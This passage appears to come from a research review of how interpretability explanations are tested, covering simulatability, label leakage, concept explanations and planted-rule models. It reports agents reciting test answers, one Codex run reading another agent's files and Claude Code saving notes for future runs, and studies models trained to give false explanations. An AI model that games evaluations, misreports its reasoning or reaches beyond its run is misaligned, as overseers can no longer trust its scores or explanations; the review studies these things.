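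A printout gives false transparency when it leads readers to trust something they would not trust if they knew the whole model. *How do I fool you?* (2019) similarly defines an explanation as misleading if users who see it make the wrong decision about whether to trust the model. By that standard, HingeEBM's heading is worse than its equation, because a reader who sees "Ridge Regression" has no reason to suspect a second stage. HingeEBM could fix much of the problem by printing a line that states that the equation is an approximation, how much of the model's output it reproduces, and where it fails.

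A model can also have a hidden part that leaves some of the printout exactly true. *The Standard Interpretable Model* proposes that the hidden part may shift a prediction but must not change how the prediction responds to changes in a printed input. Suppose the printed equation has a slope of 2 for age, and the hidden part depends only on an unprinted input. Predictions from the equation will be inaccurate, but one more year of age will always add 2 to the model's prediction. HingeEBM fails this condition because its second stage uses the same inputs as the equation, so changing x₂ also changes the hidden correction.

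A printout can agree closely with a model on average and still omit what makes the model accurate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. The linear model reproduced those predictions with an R² of 0.92. On the actual costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, an ordinary linear regression 0.78 and the linear imitation 0.67. The imitation missed only a small part of the network's behaviour, but that part contained the network's whole advantage over simpler models. An analyst who chooses HingeEBM for its accuracy and then studies its equation could miss the source of that accuracy in the same way.

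Agreement can also vary a lot across the data. In Eshbaugh's second example, on Californian house prices, a linear imitation matched the network with an R² of about 0.65 in the middle of the income range but 0.29 in the poorest tenth. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports a similar pattern for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Simplified versions matched the originals on familiar data but less closely on unfamiliar data. Testers should therefore check printouts separately on extreme and unusual inputs.

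Testers can check whether an explanation matches the model without using a reader. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turn an explanation into a predictor and measure how well it reproduces the model's output on held-out data. They fit only an overall level, because a flexible program could learn the model's behaviour independently of the explanation and hide the explanation's faults. A printed equation is already a predictor, so testers could run it next to the model on all 65 datasets with almost no extra computation. They can also check individual claims as *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) recommends, by editing an input and running the model. For example, if a printout gives x₂ a slope of 1.54, testers can raise x₂ by one from several starting points and see whether the output rises by 1.54 each time.

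This check can't replace the reading tests, because a printout with thousands of leaves could match its model perfectly and still be unreadable. Simplicity alone is also a poor guide. When Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations, the damaged versions scored better on two common measures of simplicity.

The search can change the threshold for an acceptable approximation. SmartAdditive prints a curve as a straight line only if the line has an R² above 0.90, and otherwise prints a table of values, so it would have printed 3·max(0, x) as a table. A later variant lowered the threshold to 0.70 and would print the misleading straight line.

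### Did the models help with data analysis?

Singh and colleagues also tested whether their ten models help AI agents analyse the 13 datasets in BLADE. Each dataset comes with a research question, such as whether gender affects mortgage decisions. GPT-4o compared each analysis with one by human experts and scored its correctness, completeness and clarity from 1 to 10. Each agent analysed each dataset three times, and GPT-4o judged each analysis three times.

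| Agent | Standard tools | With the ten new models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 73% |
| Copilot with Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 8% |

The agents with the lowest scores gained the most, partly because they had the most room to improve. Singh and colleagues write that every agent improved on all 13 datasets, but their detailed results include one small fall, from 7.9 to 7.7, for Copilot with Sonnet 4.5.

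To test whether agents did better simply because the prompt drew their attention to a particular package, Singh and colleagues used the same wording to recommend two existing packages, imodels and interpretML. The two Copilot agents' scores changed by less than 4% in either direction, and Codex's rose by just under 3%, so emphasis alone doesn't explain most of the gains. But the new package also came with a guide to using the models, which may have led the agents to write fuller analyses, so the controls don't fully separate the effect of the models from that of the guide.

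GPT-4o's role as judge is a bigger concern, because it was also the reader in the main search. The search therefore favoured printouts that GPT-4o finds easy to use, and GPT-4o may also give higher scores to analyses based on them. The original scoring in *BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) depends less on a judge's overall impression. It compares an agent's choices of variables, data transformations and statistical models with choices that experts approved. It gives no marks for clarity, so using it would show whether the agents made better decisions or only presented them better.

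On the mortgage question, agents reported a small effect of gender because HingeEBM's equation has a coefficient for every input it keeps. The score of Copilot with Gemini rose from 4.6 to 8.6. But the standard tools already included linear regression, which also prints coefficients, so the benefit may have come from prompting the agent to look at them. HingeEBM's second stage can also use gender, so the printed coefficient may not be the full effect of gender in the model.

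Small effects like this also need checking for noise. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had Codex analyse 11 real datasets and found that six did not support a positive answer well, though a single run might give one.

Singh and colleagues also cite a "strong correlation" between held-out interpretability scores and performance on BLADE as evidence that their tests measure something useful. They don't show this correlation, and their appendix on BLADE contains only the average scores for each agent and dataset. The experiment could not have measured it either, because the agents received all ten models as one package, so no model has its own BLADE score. To measure the correlation, they would have to give agents one model at a time and include some with low interpretability scores, since the ten in the package all scored between 68% and 80%.

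### Limitations and fixes

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may be a biased judge, that their tests don't cover every aspect of interpretability, and that particular applications may need their own tests. They also accept that their score is an imperfect measure, as the recited answers show. Their main proposal is to hide the tests from the agent behind an interface.

The Quran experiment supports this idea, since recitation stopped after Askarbekuly and colleagues removed the answers and held out recordings. Because they made four changes at once, nobody knows which mattered most. They also found that agents look for information in places the testers had not considered. One Codex run read another agent's unfinished program through shared project files, and Claude Code twice saved notes for "future runs". Hiding the tests will therefore work only if testers also cut each run off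 from earlier ones.

Hidden tests would not prevent mismatches like HingeEBM's. An agent that never saw a test question could still learn from its scores that a simple printout raises interpretability and a complicated predictor raises accuracy. Testers could remove this incentive by measuring the accuracy of predictions made from the printed description instead of the model's own predictions. HingeEBM's accuracy score would then reflect only its linear equation, while the score of a small tree that prints all its branches would not change.

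## Passing without using the description: prior knowledge and leaked answers

A reader can correctly predict a model's output without learning anything about how the model works. Suppose a network guesses professions from biographies, and one biography mentions root canals. The reader can answer "dentist" just from knowing that dentists perform root canals. The description can also give away the answer, for instance by beginning "This person is a dentist because".

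### Uplift

Readers can sometimes predict a model's output by solving the task themselves. Testers can detect this by measuring uplift, the accuracy that the description adds. Raw accuracy can be high even when uplift is zero. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained the language model T5 on SNLI, a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. T5 chose the correct label 88% of the time, so a reader who knew every correct label, and nothing about T5, would predict its output 88% of the time. If a description raised that to 90%, the uplift would be only 2 points.

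This reader can gain at most 12 points, all on cases that T5 gets wrong. Testers can divide the uplift by the largest possible gain, or choose cases that allow a larger one. Hase and Bansal did the second, picking inputs so that their networks were right on exactly half of them.

### Adjusting for leaked answers

Uplift doesn't correct for leaked answers, because an explanation that states the answer greatly raises accuracy. This problem is called label leakage, and Hase and colleagues proposed a score that adjusts for it. In their causal diagram, the input, the meaning of the explanation, and whether the explanation gives away the output all affect whether the reader predicts correctly. The score is meant to measure only the effect of the meaning.

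To remove the effect of the input, they subtract the reader's result on the input alone. To control for leakage, they first show the reader the explanation without the input. If the reader can still predict the output, they count the explanation as leaking. They then calculate the average gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations:

LAS₁ = average of (correct with input and explanation − correct with input alone), over leaking cases

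LAS₀ = the same average over non-leaking cases

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

"Correct" is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, so a single case can contribute 1, 0 or −1. The two groups have equal weight whatever their sizes.

In the table's invented example, two explainers, A and B, explain the same 100 predictions to a reader who gets 66 right without any explanation.

| | Explainer A | Explainer B |
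|---|---|---|
| Leaking explanations | 80 | 40 |
| Correct on these, without and with explanation | 56, then 80 | 26, then 36 |
| Non-leaking explanations | 20 | 60 |
| Correct on these, without and with explanation | 10, then 5 | 40, then 43 |
| Accuracy with explanations | 85% | 79% |
| Uplift | 19 points | 13 points |
| LAS | 2.5 points | 15 points |

Explainer A has the higher accuracy and the higher uplift because most of its explanations give the answer away. When they don't, they mislead the reader, whose correct predictions fall from 10 out of 20 to 5. The gain of 30 points on leaking cases and the loss of 25 on the others average to a gain of 2.5 points. Explainer B helps in both groups, by 25 points on leaking cases and 5 on the others.

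Hase and colleagues found similar disagreements in real explanations. Besides SNLI, they used CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Some of their systems wrote an explanation to fit an answer, and others wrote one from the question alone. In the first row, people wrote the explanations and the reader predicted the label people had given.

| Who wrote the explanation, and how | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA LAS | SNLI accuracy | SNLI LAS |
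|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 | 98.4% | 4.3 |
| One network, to fit its own answer | 92.3% | −1.3 | 99.97% | 4.3 |
| One network, from the question alone | 81.1% | −7.1 | 93.7% | −15.8 |
| Separate networks, one explanation per possible answer | 88.5% | 10.3 | 99.8% | 6.7 |
| Separate networks, from the question alone | 82.2% | 3.8 | 93.9% | 0.6 |

On CommonsenseQA, the explanations with the highest raw accuracy have a negative adjusted score. On SNLI, the two kinds of explanation written from the question alone have almost the same accuracy, but their adjusted scores differ by 16 points.

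A good explanation can leak the answer. Hase and colleagues estimate that people's own explanations leak about 85% of the time on CommonsenseQA and 97% on SNLI, since a good reason often points to a single answer. One CommonsenseQA question asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. For the answer "exhaustion", a network generated the explanation "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", which leaks the answer but also connects it to the question. On SNLI, the wording alone can leak the answer, as when an explanation that starts "You can not infer" suggests the label for "neither" whatever the sentences are about.

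The adjustment is only partial because gains on leaking cases still make up half the score. Explainer A therefore gets credit for 30 points that it may have earned just by stating answers. If almost every explanation leaks, the other half of the score depends on a handful of cases, and if every explanation leaks, that half can't be calculated. The score of 4.3 for the network that explained its own SNLI answers has a margin of error of 4.1.

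The scores also depend on details of the set-up. Hase and colleagues used a T5 model as the reader and trained it with the input or the explanation randomly hidden, because otherwise the reader relied too heavily on explanations. When they retrained everything from two other random starting points, the SNLI score of −15.8 became −5.6 and −4.7. With a different language model as the reader, the score for human-written SNLI explanations fell from 4.3 to −1.1.

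Three of the researchers also did the reader's task on 600 cases. Their results correlated with the T5 reader's at 0.53 for which explanations leaked, but at only 0.29 for gains on individual cases. In a separate experiment, crowd workers rated the explanations, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer. Asking people which explanations they like may therefore favour the leakage that the adjusted score is meant to discount.

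### Highlighted words can leak too

Explanations that only highlight words in the input may still leak the subject model's answers. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, assumed that they could not. They trained one reader with highlights and one without, and measured how well each imitated the subject model. Highlights that linked phrases in different parts of the input raised the reader's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, by up to 7.9 points. The reader had the highlights for the test cases as well as the training cases.

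Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, show that highlights can leak the answer. Many common methods, including LIME, score words by how much they support one chosen class. Words that count against that class get low scores and drop out of the highlights, so the class looks more likely than it is. In their example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital based on the full discharge summary, which says that the patient "denies chest pain". If the highlights leave out "denies", the chance appears to be 80%.

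Jethani and colleagues prove that highlights calculated for the correct label can predict it better than the whole input can. Highlights calculated for the model's predicted class can't, on average, predict the correct label better than the whole input, but they can still exaggerate the evidence for the predicted class, which is what the reader has to guess in a simulatability test. Some of the gain that Sun and colleagues measured could therefore be leakage, especially since their best phrase highlights came from integrated gradients, which Jethani and colleagues list as class-dependent. Testers could check for this by showing the reader highlights for a randomly chosen class and seeing whether its predictions follow them.

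A simpler precaution is to leave out explanations for the test cases. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) did this in *ConSim*, which tests concept explanations. These describe a network's internal activity in terms of ideas such as "dentistry". The reader first learns about the task and sometimes sees which concepts matter for each class. It then studies examples of the network's predictions, with or without explanations. Finally, it predicts the network's output for new texts without seeing explanations for them.

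### Scoring 70% from the class names

In September 2026, Poché and colleagues published a replication of ConSim with more kinds of explanation. They used six sets of texts: biographies, film reviews from two websites, news articles, and two collections of messages labelled by emotion. Two of the sets have 28 classes each, so the researchers used groups of three classes that the network often confused, such as dentist, physician and surgeon. The four readers were Qwen-3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4. The table lists what each prompt contained besides the text to be classified.

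| Prompt | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Class names only | A description of the task |
| Examples only | The task and 20 texts with the network's predictions |
| Concepts, first version | The task and the concepts that matter for each class |
| Concepts, second version | The same, plus the 20 examples |
| Concepts, third version | The same, plus the concepts that mattered in each example |
| Word weights | The task and the 20 examples, with a weight for each word |
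| Written reasons | The task and the 20 examples, with a reason for each prediction |

The first two prompts are controls. Poché and colleagues compared the first version of the concept prompt with the class-names prompt, and every other explanation with the examples-only prompt. They chose texts so that the network was right on half of them, which means a reader who always gave the correct label would score about 50%.

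Given only the class names, readers scored above 70% on several datasets. Suppose the network is wrong on 50 of 100 examples, and a reader correctly predicts its output on 70. At most 50 of those 70 can be examples the network got right, so at least 20 must be among its errors. The reader has therefore matched at least 40% of the network's mistakes without seeing any of its predictions. Presumably the reader made the same mistakes independently. For example, if a surgeon's biography reads like a physician's, both may label it "physician".

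On IMDB, one of the film-review sets, every reader matched the true label more than 90% of the time when given only the class names. Reviews there are either positive or negative, so a reader who gives the true label mispredicts the network whenever it errs. As a result, agreement with the network stayed between 45% and 53% on all the prompts. A description that showed the reader when the network goes wrong could have nearly doubled that score, but none of the explanations did.

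Across all the datasets, concept explanations generally raised the scores of Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 by one to three points. Written reasons did not reliably raise any reader's score. The readers' predictions also changed little from prompt to prompt, with any two prompts producing the same answer 77% to 90% of the time. In another version, Poché and colleagues told the reader to reproduce the classifier's output even when the reader disagreed with it, which generally lowered the scores.

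The quality of the concepts made surprisingly little difference to the scores. For the classes "dentist", "physician" and "surgeon", the sparse autoencoder described "dentist" with fitting words such as "teeth". Another method gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as a concept that counts against "dentist" and for "physician", and displayed nothing for "surgeon". Both methods scored 0.712, averaged over the three concept prompts.

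Explanations helped most on GoEmotions, where the reader has to separate classes such as anger, annoyance and neutral. The network does poorly there, with an F1 score of 54. Readers also scored lower there without explanations, so explanations had more room to improve their scores.

Poché and colleagues suggest that the readers rely mostly on prior knowledge of the task. They add that their results don't show that readers ignore the explanations. A small uplift could mean that the explanations contain little new information, or that the readers fail to use what the explanations contain. The largest reader had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and none of the readers reasoned step by step before answering. Some of these datasets were probably also in their training data. A stronger reader might benefit more from the same explanations, but it might also be better at solving the tasks without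 them.

### Hiding the class names

The original ConSim study had already run into this problem. With GPT-4o-mini as the reader and real class names in the prompts, Poché and colleagues found no difference between prompts with and without explanations, and suspected that the model wasn't using the concepts. They therefore replaced the names with codes, such as "Class_0" for "Surgeon", which a reader can't recognise from general knowledge. With the codes, the explanations produced a clear gain.

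The replication shows that this gain can come from leakage. If an explanation associates Class_0 with scalpels and operating theatres, the reader can work out that Class_0 means "surgeon" and go back to solving the task. Poché and colleagues tested this with a baseline they call classes-as-concepts, in which the only concept for each class is its real name. The explanation for Class_0 is then "surgeon", which gives no information about how the network makes decisions.

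This baseline, a list of names, beat every real method. With Qwen as the reader, it raised the average score by 0.138 over no explanation, which was 0.022 more than the best real method, the sparse autoencoder. When the prompt already contained the real class names, the baseline raised the score by only 0.002.

Replacing class names in the explanations too would still leave synonyms and related words that can reveal the same thing. Testers can instead use the leak baseline as the score to beat. This baseline gives the reader only the meanings of the codes, so an explanation that scores higher must add something. By that standard, there was no evidence that any of the concept methods conveyed anything about the network beyond its class names.

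Poché and colleagues recommend including such a baseline whenever class names are hidden. They also recommend using several readers and reporting each one's results separately, repeating the test often enough to get stable estimates, and reporting effect sizes as well as significance. They suggest using unfamiliar or difficult tasks and including extra cases where the subject model is wrong.

Extra errors can create a new shortcut if there are only two classes. Suppose the network is wrong on 90% of the test cases. A reader who works out the true label and gives the opposite will score 90% without knowing anything else about the network. If the network is wrong on half the cases, giving the true label and giving its opposite both score 50%.

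### What would an empty printout score?

Singh and colleagues say that a model can't score highly on their tests unless its printout contains the necessary information. They don't report a control that would confirm this, such as the score of an empty or scrambled printout.

Their tests do make prior knowledge less useful. The data are artificial and the inputs have names like x₀ and x₁, so the reader can't use facts about medicine or house prices. With real column names, most readers would guess that a model of health risk predicts a higher risk for older patients, whatever the printout contains. Testers who use real data can rename the columns in both the printout and the questions. This is safer than hiding class names in ConSim, because a reader who works out that x₀ means age still needs the coefficient to give an exact prediction.

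A reader could still learn the testers' habits. In every development test whose formula Singh and colleagues publish, x₀ has the largest coefficient, as in 3x₀ + 2x₁ + 1.5x₀x₁ and 5·exp(−x₀) + 2x₁. A reader with no printout could answer "x₀" whenever asked for the most important input and would often be right. The answer to the held-out version of that question varies between tests, so this guess is less useful there.

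A question can also contain enough information to be answered without the description. Suppose the question is what the ridge model predicts at x₀ = 3 with the other inputs at zero, and it includes the prediction at x₀ = 2, which is 5.97. A reader without the equation can assume that the output is proportional to x₀ and answer 5.97 × 3/2 ≈ 8.96, which is close to the correct answer of 8.95.

Random guessing should pass few of the held-out tests. About ten of the 157 questions seem to have only two likely answers, such as which of two inputs matters more, and guessing would pass about five of them. If guessing also passes 3% of the other 147, that adds about four more, for a total of around 6%. A language model guesses less randomly, so it could score higher.

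TabPFN scored 17% with GPT-4o as the reader. Its printout seems to give the reader little to calculate with, so this is the closest available measure of what a reader would score without a useful printout. Most of linear regression's 69% therefore probably comes from the printout. This is less certain for individual kinds of question. Models passed 50% of the held-out tests that compare the predictions for two inputs, and 56% of those about whether the output rises or falls with an input. If the reader has only two answers to choose from, it might do just as well with an empty printout.

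A scrambled printout tests something else, which is whether the reader uses what it sees. In the ridge equation, testers could move the coefficients to different inputs:

y = 1.97·x₀ + 0.03·x₁ + 2.98·x₂ + 0.01

The table shows how a reader who trusts this equation would answer.

| Question | Correct answer | Answer from the scrambled equation |
|---|---|---|
| What is the output at (2, 0, 0)? | 5.97 | 3.95 |
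| Which input matters most? | x₀ | x₂ |
| What is the output at (1, 1, 1)? | 4.99 | 4.99 |
| Are ten operations enough to compute the model? | Yes | Yes |

A reader that uses the printout will now get the first two questions wrong. If it still answers them correctly, it must be getting the answers from somewhere else. The last two questions can't be used to detect this, because the sum of the coefficients and the length of the equation haven't changed. Testers should therefore choose inputs with different values and look at the results for each question separately.

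The same control could help settle the question Poché and colleagues left open. If testers swapped the concepts for "dentist" and "surgeon" and the reader's predictions stayed the same, the reader would not be using the concepts. Instructions are a weaker safeguard because they don't show what the reader did. For example, Singh and colleagues told Claude Haiku 4.5 to use only the printed model, but it may not have complied.

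When one printout has to serve for every question, held-out questions are the better check for leaked answers. Hase and colleagues' method of showing the reader the explanation alone doesn't carry over, because an equation has no particular answer until someone asks a question. Searching the printout for the correct answer is also unreliable. It would catch a recited "5.97", but it would also flag the coefficient 1.97 as a leak when the question asks for the effect of raising x₁ by one, even though the reader is using the equation properly.

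An empty control would require running the held-out tests once more, which would take less than half a percent of the tokens the reader used during Singh and colleagues' searches.

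## Held-out prediction tests for language models

A language model has billions of weights, too many to read like a regression equation. Testers instead give a reader an explanation, or the output of a tool that examines the model's internals, and measure how much better the reader then predicts the model's outputs on new inputs.

In 2023, Mills and colleagues built ALMANACS, an early benchmark of this kind. Its questions cover twelve topics, such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas, and have no correct answers, so a reader can't predict the model simply by solving the task. Each question comes from a template, a short scenario with five gaps and 15 possible phrases for each, which gives about 759,000 versions per template. Mills and colleagues held out some of the phrases, so the test questions include wordings the reader has never seen the model respond to.

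For each test question, GPT-4 saw the ten most similar training questions and the subject model's answers to them, with or without explanations. It never saw an explanation for the test question itself, since that could leak the answer. On average, explanations didn't help. For one subject model, the prediction error was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 or 0.10 with each of the four kinds. For the other, it was 0.08 without them and between 0.08 and 0.10 with them. A logistic regression that used no explanations did almost as well, with errors of 0.11 and 0.09. Results varied more on single topics, and one model's own rationales raised the error on questions about situational awareness from 0.12 to 0.27.

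### Predicting nearby cases

Both of those subject models were small, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. In February 2026, Mayne, Kang and colleagues got better results with 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 (*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*). Each model answered a question and explained its answer. Five language models served as readers. A reader saw the question, the answer and a slightly different question, and predicted the model's answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it.

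Mayne and colleagues scored the explanations by their normalised simulatability gain:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The numerator is the uplift and the denominator is the largest possible uplift. For Claude Haiku 4.5, explanations raised the readers' accuracy from 72.0% to 79.5%, which gives

(79.5 − 72.0) / (100 − 72.0) = 7.5 / 28.0 ≈ 27%

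For Claude Opus 4.5, the uplift was slightly smaller, from 74.0% to 81.4%. But the readers had less room to improve, so the normalised gain is slightly higher, at 7.4 / 26.0 ≈ 28%. A normalised gain of 100% would mean the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative one would mean they made predictions worse.

| Subject model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Explanations after which all five readers were wrong |
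|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 18% | 12.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 27% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 31% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% | 7.7% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 36% | 7.4% |

The normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models, and Gemma 3 4B, a fairly small model, had the highest. Very small models explained themselves badly, but Mayne and colleagues found no consistent benefit from increasing size beyond a modest level.

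The second question in each pair was the held-out case. Earlier researchers often had a program edit the first question to produce the second, which can describe an impossible person. One such method, when Mayne and colleagues tried it, changed a patient in her sixties who had gone through menopause after 40 into a woman in her thirties with the same history. They instead took their main test cases from existing data. Six of their seven datasets are tables of records, such as those of patients, employees or bank customers. They sorted numbers like age into ranges, then matched each record with its neighbours, the records that differ from it in at most two features. A template turned each record into a sentence. They also balanced the true outcomes among each record's neighbours, so that, for example, patients with and without heart disease both appeared.

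The seventh dataset, about whom a self-driving car should spare, has no such records, so the researchers generated scenarios and paired ones that had the same types of people in different numbers. They sampled 1,000 pairs from each dataset, for a total of 7,000.

### Where the gain comes from

Much of the gain came from readers predicting fewer changes that didn't happen. Without an explanation, the reader Qwen 3 32B predicted a different answer in 39% of the pairs where the subject model gave the same answer twice. With an explanation, this fell to 20%. Its accuracy rose by 18 points on those pairs and 12 points overall, so it must have gained less on pairs where the answer changed. The other four readers showed the same pattern. A reader that always predicted "same answer" would never wrongly predict a change, so testers should report that strategy's score as another baseline.

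An explanation can help even if the subject model didn't write it. Mayne and colleagues replaced some of the subject model's explanations with explanations for the same answer written by a model from a different family. The table shows the normalised gains for the top three models in each family.

| Family of subject models | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
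| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. But the substitute explanations produced about 90% of the gain, so most of what the readers learned was a plausible reason for the answer, which a different model could also supply.

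Stronger readers benefited less. The two strongest, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, gained about 5 points, while the other three gained 11 or 12. By our calculation, the two strongest still gained less after normalising, about 23% compared with about a third for the others.

Gains also varied by subject, averaging 43% on a diabetes dataset but only 6% on the self-driving car dilemmas, where explanations from some models made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was that the car should continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was that the car should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, its answer changed to swerving. They call an explanation highly misleading if all five readers predict wrongly after seeing it, which happened for roughly 5% to 15% of explanations. That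 figure overstates the harm because it includes cases the readers would have got wrong without the explanation.

Some errors are unavoidable because a model can give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a reader who knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would reach a normalised gain of 78%. The measured gain was 36%, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

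The held-out cases were also similar to the explained ones, and gains shrank as the two became less alike. On written questions about social stereotypes, where the held-out cases were edited versions of the questions, gains were 9% for Qwen 3 32B and 3% for Gemma 3 27B. The main result is therefore good evidence that explanations help language models predict similar cases in tabular data, but weaker evidence about less similar cases or other kinds of data.

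### Planting the rule

In both of these studies, the testers could check predictions but not explanations, because nobody knew why the models answered as they did. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Pando* by using planted-rule models, which testers train to follow a rule they chose. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to answer yes or no about cases with ten fields. A typical task was to decide whether to buy a car, given its price, colour, year and seven other details. Each copy learned its own decision tree, which used one to four of the fields.

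A third of the models learned to give only an answer. Another third also learned to explain their answer truthfully, for example "yes, because oversight = Low and risk > 70". The rest learned to explain their answer with a false rule based on fields that the true rule ignored. This let Zhong and colleagues compare tools in cases where asking the model yields little, where it works, and where it misleads.

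GPT-5.1 saw ten inputs with the subject model's answers, and sometimes one tool's output for those inputs. It wrote a rule that fitted these examples, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 held-out inputs. The prompts used a format that the subject models had not seen in training, so the models couldn't rely on familiar wording.

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much access to a model's internals can help:

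increase in best possible accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information about the model's answer that the tool's output adds to what the reader could already work out from the examples, the model's explanation and the new input. It is measured in nats, and the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries 0.69 nats. If a tool adds 0.02 nats, accuracy can rise by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the model's explanation already determines the answer, I is zero and no tool can raise accuracy.

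The limit applies to a perfect reader, but a real reader may overlook something in the ten examples. A tool can then help by drawing attention to it, even if the tool adds no new information. A gain for GPT-5.1 therefore doesn't prove that the tool found something only the internals could reveal.

### Results by tool and tree depth

The table gives accuracy on the held-out inputs. The depth columns cover the models that learned no explanations, and the last three columns average over all depths. Those averages have margins of error of about 2 points.

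| What the reader had besides the ten examples | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.4% | 83.9% | 64.5% | 57.2% | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanations | 97.0% | 87.1% | 64.2% | 57.3% | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 96.6% | 90.4% | 70.9% | 60.8% | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
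| Plain gradients | 96.6% | 87.7% | 68.5% | 58.6% | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 94.6% | 82.8% | 64.6% | 56.6% | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 94.1% | 81.3% | 65.9% | 58.0% | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 92.3% | 79.2% | 65.0% | 57.2% | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them for explanations was the method that worked best. It still left many errors, perhaps because Zhong and colleagues kept only the first ten tokens of each explanation, which may have cut off longer ones. False explanations made the reader's predictions slightly worse than having no explanations.

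Only the two gradient methods consistently helped, adding about 3 to 5 points when explanations were absent or false. A gradient measures how much a tiny change in part of the input would shift the model's preference for "yes" over "no". Relevance patching also scores the input fields, by tracing the decision back through the network. The other tools mostly show what the network is representing. The logit lens, for example, translates the network's intermediate activity into words.

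To find out why only some tools helped, Zhong and colleagues analysed the scores that the tools gave to fields in 80 of the car-buying models. With relevance patching, whether a field was part of the planted rule explained 56% of the variation in scores, while which field it was explained only 3%. With the logit lens, the figures were 2% and 47%. This makes sense, because a network given a description of a red car will represent the colour whether or not its decision depends on it. Gradients more directly measure what the decision depends on, which is what the reader needs to know.

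The gradient methods were better at identifying the right fields than at recovering the whole rule. With trees of depth four, all the tools scored between 57% and 61% on predictions, which is little better than always giving the model's more common answer. A tree of that depth has 15 decision points, and ten examples are too few to determine all their thresholds. But the reader's F1 score for naming the right fields was 57 with relevance patching and 34 without any tool.

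Much of the gradient methods' advantage may be available without looking inside the model. Zhong and colleagues wrote a simple program that searches for decision trees consistent with the ten examples and takes a majority vote among them. It scored 77.1% on the models without explanations and 78.5% on those with false ones, close to relevance patching's 79.7% and 78.7%. The program had an advantage because its design assumed, correctly, that the rule was a tree. Even so, its scores show that GPT-5.1 didn't use all the information in the examples, and part of the gradient methods' uplift may come from making up for this.

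The number of examples also matters. With only three, relevance patching added about 10 points when explanations were absent or false, and the gap shrank as the number of examples grew. This may partly explain why explanations helped in Mayne and colleagues' study, which gave the reader only one of the subject model's answers, but not in ALMANACS, which gave it ten.

Zhong and colleagues then had Claude Code look for better tools. It tried 78 versions in about 25 hours, testing them during development only on the car-buying models without explanations. On those models, its best version scored 2.0 points higher than relevance patching. On the held-out tests, it led by 1.4 points on the other kinds of decision and 0.8 points on models with false explanations. These differences are within the margins of error, and the search found no new source of information beyond gradients.

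### Behaviour that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method for testing explanations of behaviour that arose by itself in real models, where no rule is known in advance. Its pipeline, CHIVE, searches for strange behaviour in ordinary language models, then edits the prompts to find the cause.

CHIVE first runs the subject model on thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, picks out an unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question to determine whether a response shows it. The pipeline uses the same question throughout so that its measurements are comparable. Next, an AI agent makes 10 to 15 changes to the prompt and collects 30 new responses after each one, and another model counts how many show the behaviour. A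 judge then checks how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the pipeline discards cases where the support is weak.

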